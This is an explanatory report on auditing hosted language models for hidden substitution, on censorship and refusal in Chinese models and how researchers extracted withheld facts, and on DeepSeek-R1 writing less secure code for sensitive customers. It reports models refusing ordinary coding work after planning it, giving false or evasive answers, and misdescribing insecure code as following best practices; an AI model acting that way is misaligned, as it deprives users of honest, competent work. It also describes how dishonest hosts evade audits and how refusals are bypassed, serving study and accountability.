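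In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies serving Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the published weights. An endpoint counted as different only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and the common 16-bit version. The 11 included all four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon's, but none from Azure, Deepinfra or Together AI. The paper discloses that co-author Percy Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

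Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. The published samples suggest that its answers differed mainly in being less varied. Asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, it kept naming the same publisher and year, while the original gave several. A lower temperature could have that effect without making any single answer worse. Across endpoints and altered versions, the distance explained about 39 percent of the variation in how far their accuracy on programming problems differed. The providers of the 11 endpoints had almost certainly changed something, but the test does not show how many endpoints gave worse answers.

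### Hosts that substitute only some of the answers

A host could secretly save money by using a cheaper model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with compressed versions of Llama. When 20 percent of the answers came from the compressed version, the test flagged the host hardly more often than it would flag an honest one. For smaller models, it usually failed even when all the answers came from the compressed version, a much worse result than the earlier median. A dishonest host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either, because it can usually give only its family name, and a system prompt can tell it to give a different one.

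Some compression that these tests miss does little harm. On a general knowledge exam, the larger Llama 3 model scored 78.2 percent at full precision and 77.8 percent in an 8-bit version. The smaller model's score on a set of mathematics problems fell more, from about 20 to 15 percent.

Honest hosts also complicate testing, because they choose different temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties, and seldom document them. A test that compares them all with one reference will wrongly flag some of them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish a change of settings from a substitute model. A different setting makes the whole batch of answers slightly more or less predictable, whereas a substitute model writes a few answers that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write. The method therefore finds the temperature that best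 fits the whole batch and counts the answers that are still very unlikely at that temperature.

The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent on 26 endpoints that the company took to be honest. When a host substituted 10 percent of its answers, the method, using 200 requests, raised the alarm at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. An adapted version of the 2024 test, calibrated to tolerate the same range of honest settings, never raised it in the two set-ups where the company compared the two methods. The new method also failed completely in one set-up, even with 400 requests. The substitute in that case was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform.

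Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that certifies which program and weights produced an answer. In their trial, using this hardware reduced a busy server's output by less than 3 percent. But the company hosting the model has to install it, so the customer again depends on that company's cooperation.

### Checks on the hosts of Kimi K2

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models and also sells access to them. It has reason to check other hosts because poor hosting makes its models look bad and because the hosts compete with it for customers. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* replays a fixed set of conversations in which the model can call tools, then compares the calls with those from Moonshot's own service. In a test of K2 Thinking on 15 November 2025, Moonshot's service made 1,958 tool calls and the copy hosted by Fireworks made 1,703, or 13 percent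 fewer. All the calls from both were correctly formatted. Making fewer calls may or may not have made the Fireworks copy's answers worse.

Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between the company's own service and other hosts. The company traced a significant portion of the odd scores users had reported to wrong settings for choosing tokens, such as temperature. Another cause was the chat template, which arranges a conversation in the format the model saw in training. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer used Moonshot's verifier to investigate failed tool calls in vLLM, a popular program for running open models. It recommends copies of K2 with corrected templates. A customer would have seen a model that was bad at using tools, even though its weights were fine.

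Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, repeatedly checked hosts of K2, using 800 very short requests each time. In November 2025 almost every check of DeepInfra's endpoint showed a change, while no check of Moonshot's did. A month later the checks flagged a change in Parasail's endpoint, and Parasail's staff confirmed that they had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

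### Models without published weights

Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can run Claude or GPT-6 as a reference, but customers who buy access through a reseller can compare the reseller's model with the official service. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, do this by repeatedly asking a model to pick a letter, number or colour from a list, because models differ in which options they pick most often. An audit takes 250 requests to the reseller and costs less than five cents. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the 2024 test to resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave detectably different answers from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions.

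But if users suspect the official service itself, the only reference is its earlier answers, which someone must have saved before the dispute began. Chen, Zaharia and Zou didn't need saved answers in 2023 because OpenAI still offered the March snapshot.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* kept such a record very cheaply. Every hour, the researchers sent the single letter "x" and saved the probabilities that the service reported for the first token of the reply. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were in open models, and none were on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. This is good evidence that OpenAI kept those API models stable in the second half of 2025, although it doesn't cover ChatGPT. The method would also miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as an adjustment that makes answers end sooner, and most services don't report the probabilities it needs.

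Some of the same researchers have since found a way to do without them. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely. At temperature zero the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, and a tiny change in the model is enough to stop one of them from appearing. With five such prompts, each sent three times a day, they found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that on 29 January the company had begun to send requests for an old Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion. The switch may well have improved the answers customers received.

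### Rerunning coding tasks every day

Testing whether a model has got worse requires scoring its answers, which takes far more runs. MarginLab started the best-known public tracker for Claude Code in response to Anthropic's report on the faults of August 2025. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, MarginLab has no ties to the companies that make the leading models. Each day, MarginLab runs the newest release of Claude Code on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a collection of realistic programming jobs.

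Suppose a model's true success rate drops from p₁ to p₂. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent level, a tester needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

runs in each period. The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance.

| True fall | Runs needed before and after | Days for each at 50 runs a day |
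|---|---|---|
| 60% to 50% | 385 | 8 |
| 60% to 55% | 1,530 | 31 |
| 60% to 57% | 4,230 | 85 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes four times as many runs. The length limit that lowered Claude Code's score by about 3 percent on one of Anthropic's evaluations lasted four days, enough time for such a tracker to complete 200 runs. Even if it knew the earlier success rate exactly, it would have had only about a one in seven chance of detecting a 3-point fall.

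MarginLab's thresholds are the smallest observed changes that count as significant. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives them as 13.8 points for 50 tasks, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. A true fall of exactly that size would miss the threshold about half the time, so detecting a fall reliably requires a larger one. At the 5 percent level, daily testing would also produce about 18 false alarms a year for a model that never changed, and about nine of those would look like falls.

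The formula assumes new tasks for every run, and a tester who repeats the same tasks needs fewer runs. Suppose a model succeeds 90 percent of the time on five-eighths of the tasks and 10 percent of the time on the rest, for an average of 60 percent. When the tasks are repeated, its total score varies much less from day to day than it would with new tasks, and about 600 runs in each period would be enough to detect a general fall of 5 points. However, the result applies only to those tasks.

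A co-creator of the original SWE-bench advised running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which would be enough to notice a 5-point fall from one day to the next. MarginLab's developers put the price of 50 tasks at $100 to $150 if they paid by the token, so running 300 tasks five times would cost at least $3,000 a day. An earlier public tracker, DailyBench, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

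### Topics and motives

All these tests can miss a change that affects only one topic. For example, a tracker that runs only programming tasks could report steady results even if the model had started refusing questions about an election. Retraining on one subject can change answers about others. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on programming examples, they detected the change more than half the time using Wikipedia prompts. But a filter that sends questions about one subject to a weaker model would not affect answers about other subjects, so a tester would need prompts that trigger the filter, along with control tasks.

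These tests also cannot show why a service changed. Miao and colleagues found that for some models even a small change of settings made their test reject an endpoint still running the right model. The explanations for the changes at Parasail and Together AI came from the companies. The test results would have looked the same if Parasail had moved to worse hardware to save money.

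## Question sets, regulations and opened weights: political refusals in Chinese models

Critics say that Chinese models do far worse on a few political subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, than on others, and far worse than foreign models do on the same subjects. The complaints about GPT-4 and Claude Code, by contrast, are about a decline over time. Much of the reason Chinese models avoid political questions is public, because the Chinese government has published rules on what the models may produce.

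### What the rules require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion must have a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. In 2024, 238 services registered. The Measures exempt services not offered to the public in China.

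*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), issued by China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets numerical requirements for these duties. A company must write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then test the model on at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first sample and at most 5 percent of the second.

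The first set covers 17 kinds of risk, including terrorism, pornography and discrimination, which American companies restrict too, so the 95 percent is not a quota for political refusals. Each company also writes its own questions and may do its own grading, so 95 percent can be a much stricter standard at one company than at another.

The document covers every layer at which a company could restrict a model:

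| Layer | What TC260 asks for |
|---|---|
| Training data | No sources with more than 5 percent "illegal and unhealthy" information; at least 96 percent of a hand-checked sample of 4,000 items free of the listed risks |
| Training | Safety of the output as a main measure of success; repairs by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Filters on the live service | Some 10,000 keywords, with weekly updates; measures such as suspension for users who enter forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day |
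| Answers | The two refusal rates; at least 90 percent of sampled output free of the listed risks |

The 90 percent standard applies to what the model itself writes, before any further processing. A company that only blocked words in its app would not meet it, and would have to change the model's training or its data. TC260 also says that a company building a service on someone else's model must choose one that its developer has registered. A developer that wants Chinese firms to build on its weights therefore has a commercial reason to train the restrictions into them.

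The set of questions that a model should answer has to include questions about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". The model can refuse only a few of these questions, and its answers can't harm the nation's image. The easiest way to meet both requirements is to repeat the official account, and TC260 asks companies to guide their models towards "positive" content.

TC260 lists the developers Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Baichuan and Zhipu, which makes ChatGLM, among the drafters of the 2024 document. DeepSeek is not on that list, but it helped draft the national standard that followed, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The new standard's reference methods call for test questions in every language a service supports, such as Chinese and English. The 2024 document had no such provision, so a developer could have tested its model's refusals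 in Chinese alone.

### Chinese and American models on the same questions

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, PNAS Nexus, 2026) compared four Chinese models with five American ones, though the models date from 2023 and early 2025. Pan and Xu wrote their 145 questions in June 2023, before the Measures took effect. They took the subjects from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports on China, and from Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They asked each model the questions in 100 separate conversations, in a new random order each time, which produced 14,500 responses in each language for most models.

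| Model | Refused, in Chinese | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | About 8% |
| Five American models | 0–3% | 6–10% (GPT models only) |

A low rate of false answers can be misleading when a model refuses most questions. BaiChuan looks as accurate as the GPT models, but it answered only 40 percent of the time. The paper doesn't specify whether BaiChuan's 8 percent rate of completely inaccurate answers is a share of all responses, including refusals. If it is, about a fifth of the answers BaiChuan gave were completely inaccurate. Under either reading, DeepSeek refused or gave a completely wrong answer about half the time or more when asked these questions in Chinese.

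Pan and Xu sorted the false answers into three patterns. Some answers disputed the question, as when one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng as an activist. Others left out the main point, such as a description of internet policy that never mentioned the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Still others were invented, as when one model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

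The Chinese models' answers were also shorter. BaiChuan averaged 172 characters, the fewest of any model. Short refusals account for part of the gap, but the Chinese models still wrote less on average when Pan and Xu excluded them. Short answers alone are weak evidence of censorship, because companies also train models to be brief for other reasons. But the difference in length largely disappeared on 30 less sensitive questions, such as those about regulations or historical events that people in China can discuss openly.

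Those 30 questions served as controls. The Chinese models refused a far smaller share of them than of the full set, and neither a general habit of refusing nor a generally weaker model would explain that difference. The full set of 145 includes the controls, so the overall rates understate how often the models refused the sensitive questions. If DeepSeek refused none of the 30 controls, it refused about 45 percent of the other 115 questions.

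All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but for each model this difference was much smaller than the difference between the Chinese and American models. So a user who switched to English would still have received most of the refusals.

The study contains one hint of a change over time. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Measures took effect, and it refused much less often than the later Chinese models. They warn that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain the difference, and one early model is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

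### The American government's tests

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the test used 190 open-ended questions in English and Chinese. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that one of the models, DeepSeek V3.1, echoed 5 percent of the narratives in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

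These percentages look small beside a refusal rate of 36 percent because CAISI measured how many of the Party's talking points a model agreed with, not how often it refused to answer. A model that refuses presumably agrees with none of them, so a model could improve its score by refusing more.

CAISI also had an interest in the outcome. Its announcement quotes the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates", and CAISI itself chose which narratives counted as misleading. These are reasons to give its headline ratio less weight than the results of Pan and Xu, who took their questions from a record of what China had censored. But both studies found a difference in the same direction, even though they used different questions and scoring methods.

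CAISI repeated the test on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, using more questions. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese, as many as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. It agreed with 7 percent in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. These scores are not directly comparable with those from September because the question set was larger.

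The weakness had little to do with general ability. In the same evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and GPT-5 scored 89.8 percent. Kimi did slightly better than GPT-5 on one set of competition mathematics but was clearly behind on software engineering.

The evidence on newer models is thinner. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, but its published evaluation covers capability and cost and includes no political questions. The best recent figures come from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026), which used 90 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 all scored below 30 out of 100 for accuracy and completeness. The researchers picked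 the questions because an older Qwen model did badly on them, so the scores don't describe political questions in general. But the models from MiniMax and DeepSeek, which are separate companies from Qwen's maker, Alibaba, also did badly on these questions.

### Could the models simply not know?

Chinese censorship also removes information from the internet text that developers train models on. A model might therefore fail to answer usefully about a protest because its training data contains almost nothing about the protest, and its developer might never have decided to suppress anything.

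There is evidence for this explanation. Fortune (2026) describes a study in Nature of how Chinese propaganda gets into the text that developers use for training. The researchers identified more than three million relevant Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an openly available collection. Fortune notes that the study did not show that Beijing had deliberately manipulated any American company's models. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a classifier that distinguishes sanitised Chinese text from other Chinese text with 91 percent accuracy, and found signs of censorship bias in every model it evaluated.

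Developers can also censor training data deliberately. TC260 bars companies from training on information that China's cybersecurity rules block. A separate draft standard, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, treats criticism of Communist Party rule as unsafe content, according to its American translators. So a model's ignorance would not clear its developer of responsibility, but it would mean that the cause is in the data and that the weakness is much harder to reverse.

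Pan and Xu's results rule out ignorance less firmly than they may seem to. They identified refusals by searching short responses for certain phrases, including "I don't know", so an honest admission of ignorance would count as a refusal. They also checked that each of the 30 less sensitive subjects used as controls could be found on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. A model trained on Chinese text would know about those same subjects, so it would do better on them whether its failures elsewhere came from ignorance or suppression.

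The English questions are more helpful for identifying the cause. If gaps in Chinese text were the main cause, a model also trained on plenty of English text should answer much better in English. In Pan and Xu's study, answers in English were only somewhat better. Kimi K2 Thinking answered much better in English, but that fits both explanations. Its Chinese training text may have been one-sided, or Moonshot may have trained and tested its political answers mainly in Chinese, which was all that the 2024 document effectively required.

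Separating the two explanations requires showing that a model has the information it withholds. This is difficult with a hosted model, because an outsider can't see whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. Pan and Xu saw some filtering when they used the companies' apps by hand. Ernie Bot sometimes told the user to change the subject and then erased the whole conversation. Their main results came through the API, which could also have had filters.

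### Refusals that come with the weights

DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, so anyone with enough hardware could run it without DeepSeek's servers, app or filters. Local copies still avoided questions about Chinese politics, so at least part of this behaviour is in the weights. *R1dacted* (2025), a study by Naseh and colleagues, calls this the first case of such censorship in a model people run on their own machines. Until then, researchers had mostly seen it in chatbots on company websites.

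R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On sensitive questions it often skipped that step and either refused or gave a stock answer that praised China. One would expect such stock answers from a model whose developer has to avoid both refusals and criticism. According to Casademunt and colleagues' summary, the study also found that most of R1's refusals were political and not about safety.

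A reasoning model that lacks information usually still reasons, often arriving at a wrong guess, so the missing reasoning is evidence that the model does not simply lack information. A fixed response without any reasoning looks more like something the model learned to produce whenever it recognised the subject. It could have learned this from examples that DeepSeek wrote for the purpose, or from the answers of another model that already behaved this way. The outputs alone would look the same in either case.

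In *Steering the CensorShip* (2025), Cyberey and Evans looked for refusal in models' activations, the numbers that each layer produces as a model processes a prompt. They compared the activations for prompts that a model refuses with those for prompts it answers, and took the difference as a direction. They then measured how far the activations for a new prompt pointed in that direction. In eight models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and the Chinese company 01.AI, this measure had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.95 with how strongly the model refused.

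Researchers can also use the direction as a steering vector. Adding more of it to the model's activations as the model runs makes refusals more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. In smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, Cyberey and Evans found a second direction, linked to skipping the reasoning. When they subtracted it, the models reasoned about the sensitive subjects again and censored their answers less.

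American models have refusal directions as well, so finding one in a Chinese model isn't a sign of political censorship. The useful evidence comes from removing the direction, which adds no information about Tiananmen or Xinjiang to the model. If the model then gives a correct and specific answer, the information was already in its weights and the refusal was a separate behaviour.

DeepSeek made the smaller models by training existing Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1. The largest Llama version still made false statements much less often than R1, so Casademunt and colleagues dropped it from their study. They suggest that its rate was lower because Meta's original model was uncensored. If so, training on R1's answers passed on only part of the censorship, and the rest depended on what the underlying model had already learned.

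In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. This showed that further training could change the behaviour, which again places the cause in the weights. R1 1776 is poor evidence of what R1 knew, because the retraining covered the censored subjects and could have taught the model the missing facts. Such retraining may also leave some refusals in place. Casademunt and colleagues cite a finding by Rager and colleagues that refusals in line with the Party's positions persisted even in "decensored" variants of models.

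### Recovering the facts

Casademunt and colleagues avoided this problem by never giving the models information about the censored subjects. They worked mainly with two Qwen3 models. The smaller, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, can run on a single ordinary graphics chip. They started with 960 questions on 12 subjects and kept those that the larger model answered least accurately. For each of the final 90 questions, they compiled a list of facts by asking GPT-4.1 mini the question 20 times. A fact had to appear in at least three of the answers and pass a check by a Google model. This produced more than 1,500 facts, such as that the "Goddess of Democracy" was a symbol of the Tiananmen protests.

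They then tried several ways to get the facts out of the Qwen models:

- They put 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers, which the model had written itself, before the sensitive question.
- They wrote the first words of the answer and let the model continue.
- They dropped the chat format and had the model continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" was about to correct a censored one.
- They fine-tuned the model on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China.

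All of these worked to some degree, and fine-tuning the small model helped most. The researchers asked each question ten times and counted a fact as recovered if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. The original model recovered 26 percent of the facts, and the fine-tuned one 73 percent.

The extra facts must have come from the model's own weights, because neither the questions nor the fine-tuning examples contained them. The method also worked better when the censored models wrote the examples than when Western models did. Guessing can't explain the result. A model that had never read about the protests might guess that soldiers were involved, but it would be unlikely to guess that people remember them with a statue called the Goddess of Democracy. If it guessed ten times, it would also contradict itself, which the scoring rule would penalize.

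Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers showed the Qwen models their own answers, presented as another model's, and asked whether the answers were accurate. The models judged them almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did, which they could not have done without knowing the facts. Asking the small model directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate was less reliable, since it reported more errors after truthful answers than after false ones.

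Some methods that had little to do with honesty also made the answers more truthful, including putting ordinary chat examples before the question and fine-tuning on a standard set of everyday instructions. The researchers think the censorship may weaken in a long conversation or after a little further training. If they are right, Pan and Xu's refusal rates may understate how often the models refuse a question asked on its own, because each of their conversations contained all 145 questions. But a conversation full of refusals could also encourage more of them, and nobody has compared refusal rates in the two settings.

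The recovery has limits as evidence. The researchers preferred questions that the model sometimes answered truthfully to those it always refused, which gave them some reason to think it knew the facts. They expected that removing the refusal direction would also uncover answers to the questions it always refused, but did not design a test around those questions. The small model never reliably produced 27 percent of the facts, and it may not have known them or may still have withheld them. The list of facts also came from an American model, which matters for contested claims but much less for names, dates and symbols.

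The results for larger models are similar. Earlier examples and the "Unbiased AI" document both raised the scores of DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5 considerably and reduced the share of false statements and refusals. No method removed all false statements from any model. Lack of knowledge can't explain most of what these models leave out about the subjects in the test, though it may well explain some individual gaps.

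### What the developers decided

None of these researchers saw a developer's training records, and Pan and Xu stress that their study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals. The argument that the developers acted deliberately rests on several facts taken together. The law forbids certain content, and the technical rules, which developers helped to draft, set refusal rates and limit the model's own output. The developers' models refuse on those subjects far more than on others, even when run on someone else's computer, and have the answers in their weights. An accident could explain any one of these facts, but it is very hard to think of one that would explain them all.

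The most direct statements about companies' decisions come from the regulator, which ran a campaign against the "abuse" of AI from April to July 2025. According to its report, quoted by Pan and Xu, Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for collecting web pages. The report also said that 360 and DeepInsight had improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content. These accounts cover data and filters. The published evidence is strongest for training, but no comparable statement describes what a developer did at that stage.

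Refusals and official answers are therefore deliberate, in an unusually strong sense. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort, it accepted worse answers in exchange for speed, whereas a developer who trains a model not to discuss Tiananmen wants the loss that users complain about. It is less clear that Chinese developers wanted foreign users to experience it. The Measures didn't require them to restrict services they don't offer in China, and publishing one set of weights for everybody may have been cheaper than making two.

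The causes of the worst errors are harder to identify. TC260 also tells companies to reduce mistakes in what their models write, so it is unlikely that anyone intended a model to describe Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist. The model may have made this up because its training data contained little about him, in which case the error would be a side effect of the censorship. Models also refuse some questions on subjects that no rule mentions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) reports that R1 also wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned certain sensitive groups or places, so the side effects may extend to work with no political content.

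Researchers could learn more about when the restrictions enter by comparing the finished assistant with its "base" model, the version that has been pre-trained but not yet trained to behave as an assistant, which developers sometimes publish. If the base model's answers freely included the facts and the assistant's did not, the suppression would have to come from the later training, where developers choose the examples. If the base model's answers already repeated the official account, filtered or one-sided pre-training data would be the more likely source.

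## Adding a sensitive word to an unrelated task: insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

Researchers at the American security company CrowdStrike tested whether R1's political restrictions also affect work unrelated to politics. They asked the model for ordinary programs and varied only the description of the customer. They report in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that R1 wrote insecure code more often for customers connected with subjects the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

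The researchers ran the full R1 model from its published weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not have affected the results. They wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They put the trigger words in the system prompt, which began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and continued with a phrase such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They paired each task with 121 versions of the system prompt and sent each of the 6,050 combinations five times, for 30,250 requests per model. Another language model then scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

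CrowdStrike published its list of phrases but not how it combined them. The total of 121 versions suggests that it used 13 named organisations on their own and paired 12 other descriptions of the customer with nine places or groups, counting a blank in each list (13 + 12 × 9 = 121). If so, 12 versions mentioned Tibet. Each version produced 250 responses.

### Eight more insecure programs in a hundred

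R1 produced vulnerable code in 19 percent of its responses when no phrase was added. Uren gives the rate for a Western open model as 16 percent. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 percent. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43 percent in relative terms, which CrowdStrike rounded to "almost 50%" and, in its introduction, "up to 50%".

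Someone who sees only the relative figure may think that half the programs were insecure, or that the rate rose by 50 points to 69 percent. VentureBeat wrote in a headline that DeepSeek injects 50 percent more security bugs, but the researchers had counted insecure responses, not bugs. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* left out "up to" and applied the 50 percent to politically sensitive terms in general. FDD (2025), a think tank in Washington, wrote that the model's efficacy "declined dramatically" when given politically sensitive slogans. But the phrases described customers and were not slogans, and nearly three-quarters of the programs for the Tibetan control system still passed.

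CrowdStrike states that mentioning Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, but it gives a rate only for the Tibetan control system. Uren suspected that the company had picked an especially bad result.

CrowdStrike also describes two of R1's answers to a request for code to process PayPal payments. Without an added phrase, R1 wrote secure code. When the request said the code was for "a financial institution based in Tibet", R1 put secret values directly into the code, handled users' data insecurely and produced invalid PHP, yet wrote that the code followed "PayPal's best practices". This pair of answers is weak evidence, because R1 writes insecure code about one time in five anyway. The requests also differed by the whole phrase, so the words "financial institution", rather than "Tibet", could have caused the difference.

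In a follow-up, the researchers used several trigger words in one prompt and asked for a website for a Uyghur community centre. R1 built a working site, but anyone could open its administration page and see users' personal data. The researchers repeated the request and found severe flaws every time. R1 protected stored passwords badly or not at all in 35 percent of the versions. The flaws were milder when the website was for a football fan club. CrowdStrike doesn't say how many sites of either kind it examined.

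### A plan, then a refusal

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, while Western models almost always complied. These refusals are much clearer evidence of a topic-specific effect than the insecure code, because the gap between R1 and the Western models is large and a refusal is easy to recognise.

Before refusing, R1 sometimes wrote in its visible reasoning that Falun Gong was "a sensitive group" and that helping might be against policies, but that it would focus on the technical side. It wrote a detailed plan, often with pieces of code, but its final answer was only "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch" because it had to come from the model's weights. *DeepSeek Has 'Kill Switch' to Shut Down Topics That Beijing Wants Censored* (Fu, 2025) quotes Stefan Stein, the lead researcher, as saying it was "almost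 as if there was like a mental switch".

When users ask R1 directly about Chinese politics, it often skips its reasoning. Perhaps a coding task triggers normal reasoning, and the learned refusal begins only with the final answer. Whether or not this explanation is right, R1 was able to complete the coding tasks it refused.

The refusals also make the security figures harder to interpret. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it excluded refusals from the rates. If it did, the rate for Falun Gong covers only the tasks R1 agreed to do. Suppose R1 normally writes insecure code for 5 percent of requests on half the tasks and 33 percent on the other half, or 19 percent overall. If it refused 70 percent of requests for the safer tasks and 20 percent for the riskier ones, it would refuse 45 percent in total. About 25 percent of the remaining programs would then be insecure, even though R1 had not written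 worse code for any task. If it mostly refused the riskier tasks, the rate would fall instead.

### An industrial control system without Tibet

The phrase about Tibet also described the customer as running an industrial control system. The Washington Post's report on CrowdStrike's tests, which appeared in September 2025, two months before the company published them, helps to separate the effects of these two details. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, the Post gave a rate of 22.8 percent for industrial control systems in general and 42.1 percent when the request came from the Islamic State.

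If the September and November figures come from the same experiment, mentioning a control system raised the rate by 3.8 points and adding Tibet raised it by another 4.4. Nearly half of the published increase would then come from mentioning the control system. The rates of 22.8 and 27.2 percent are exactly 57 and 68 responses out of 250, which is consistent with a shared experiment but doesn't prove there was one. If Tibet had no effect, a gap of at least 4.4 points would still occur by chance about one time in four.

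Chance is unlikely to explain the much higher rate for the Islamic State, even though R1 refused 61 percent of those requests, which may have left fewer than 100 programs to score. But the cause could be something other than Chinese politics, because the Islamic State is a terrorist organisation and Western companies also train their models not to help terrorists. This result, the largest published effect, suggests that the customer's identity can change the quality of R1's code, but it doesn't show that political censorship is the reason.

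The Decoder also summarised the Post's report, under the headline *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*. In November, CrowdStrike did not name Taiwan among its examples of words that made the code significantly less secure.

### The worst of many comparisons

CrowdStrike could compare R1's baseline with 120 other versions of the prompt. Even if none of the added phrases had an effect, about six of those comparisons would be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and about three of the six would show worse code. If R1's true rate of insecure code were 19 percent for every version, the highest of the 120 measured rates would typically be about 25 percent, assuming 250 independent responses per version. The measured rates would actually vary somewhat less than this, because every version used the same tasks.

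Taken alone, a gap as large as the one between 19 and 27.2 percent would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. That is reasonable evidence if the researchers chose the Tibetan control system in advance, but weak evidence if they picked it afterwards as one of the worst results. CrowdStrike calls several differences statistically significant but publishes no p-values and doesn't mention any correction for the number of comparisons.

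The company probably has better evidence than it published. If 12 versions of the prompt mentioned Tibet and 12 mentioned the USA, it has 3,000 responses for each, enough to detect a difference of about 3 percentage points. Publishing a table of all 121 rates would address much of Uren's criticism.

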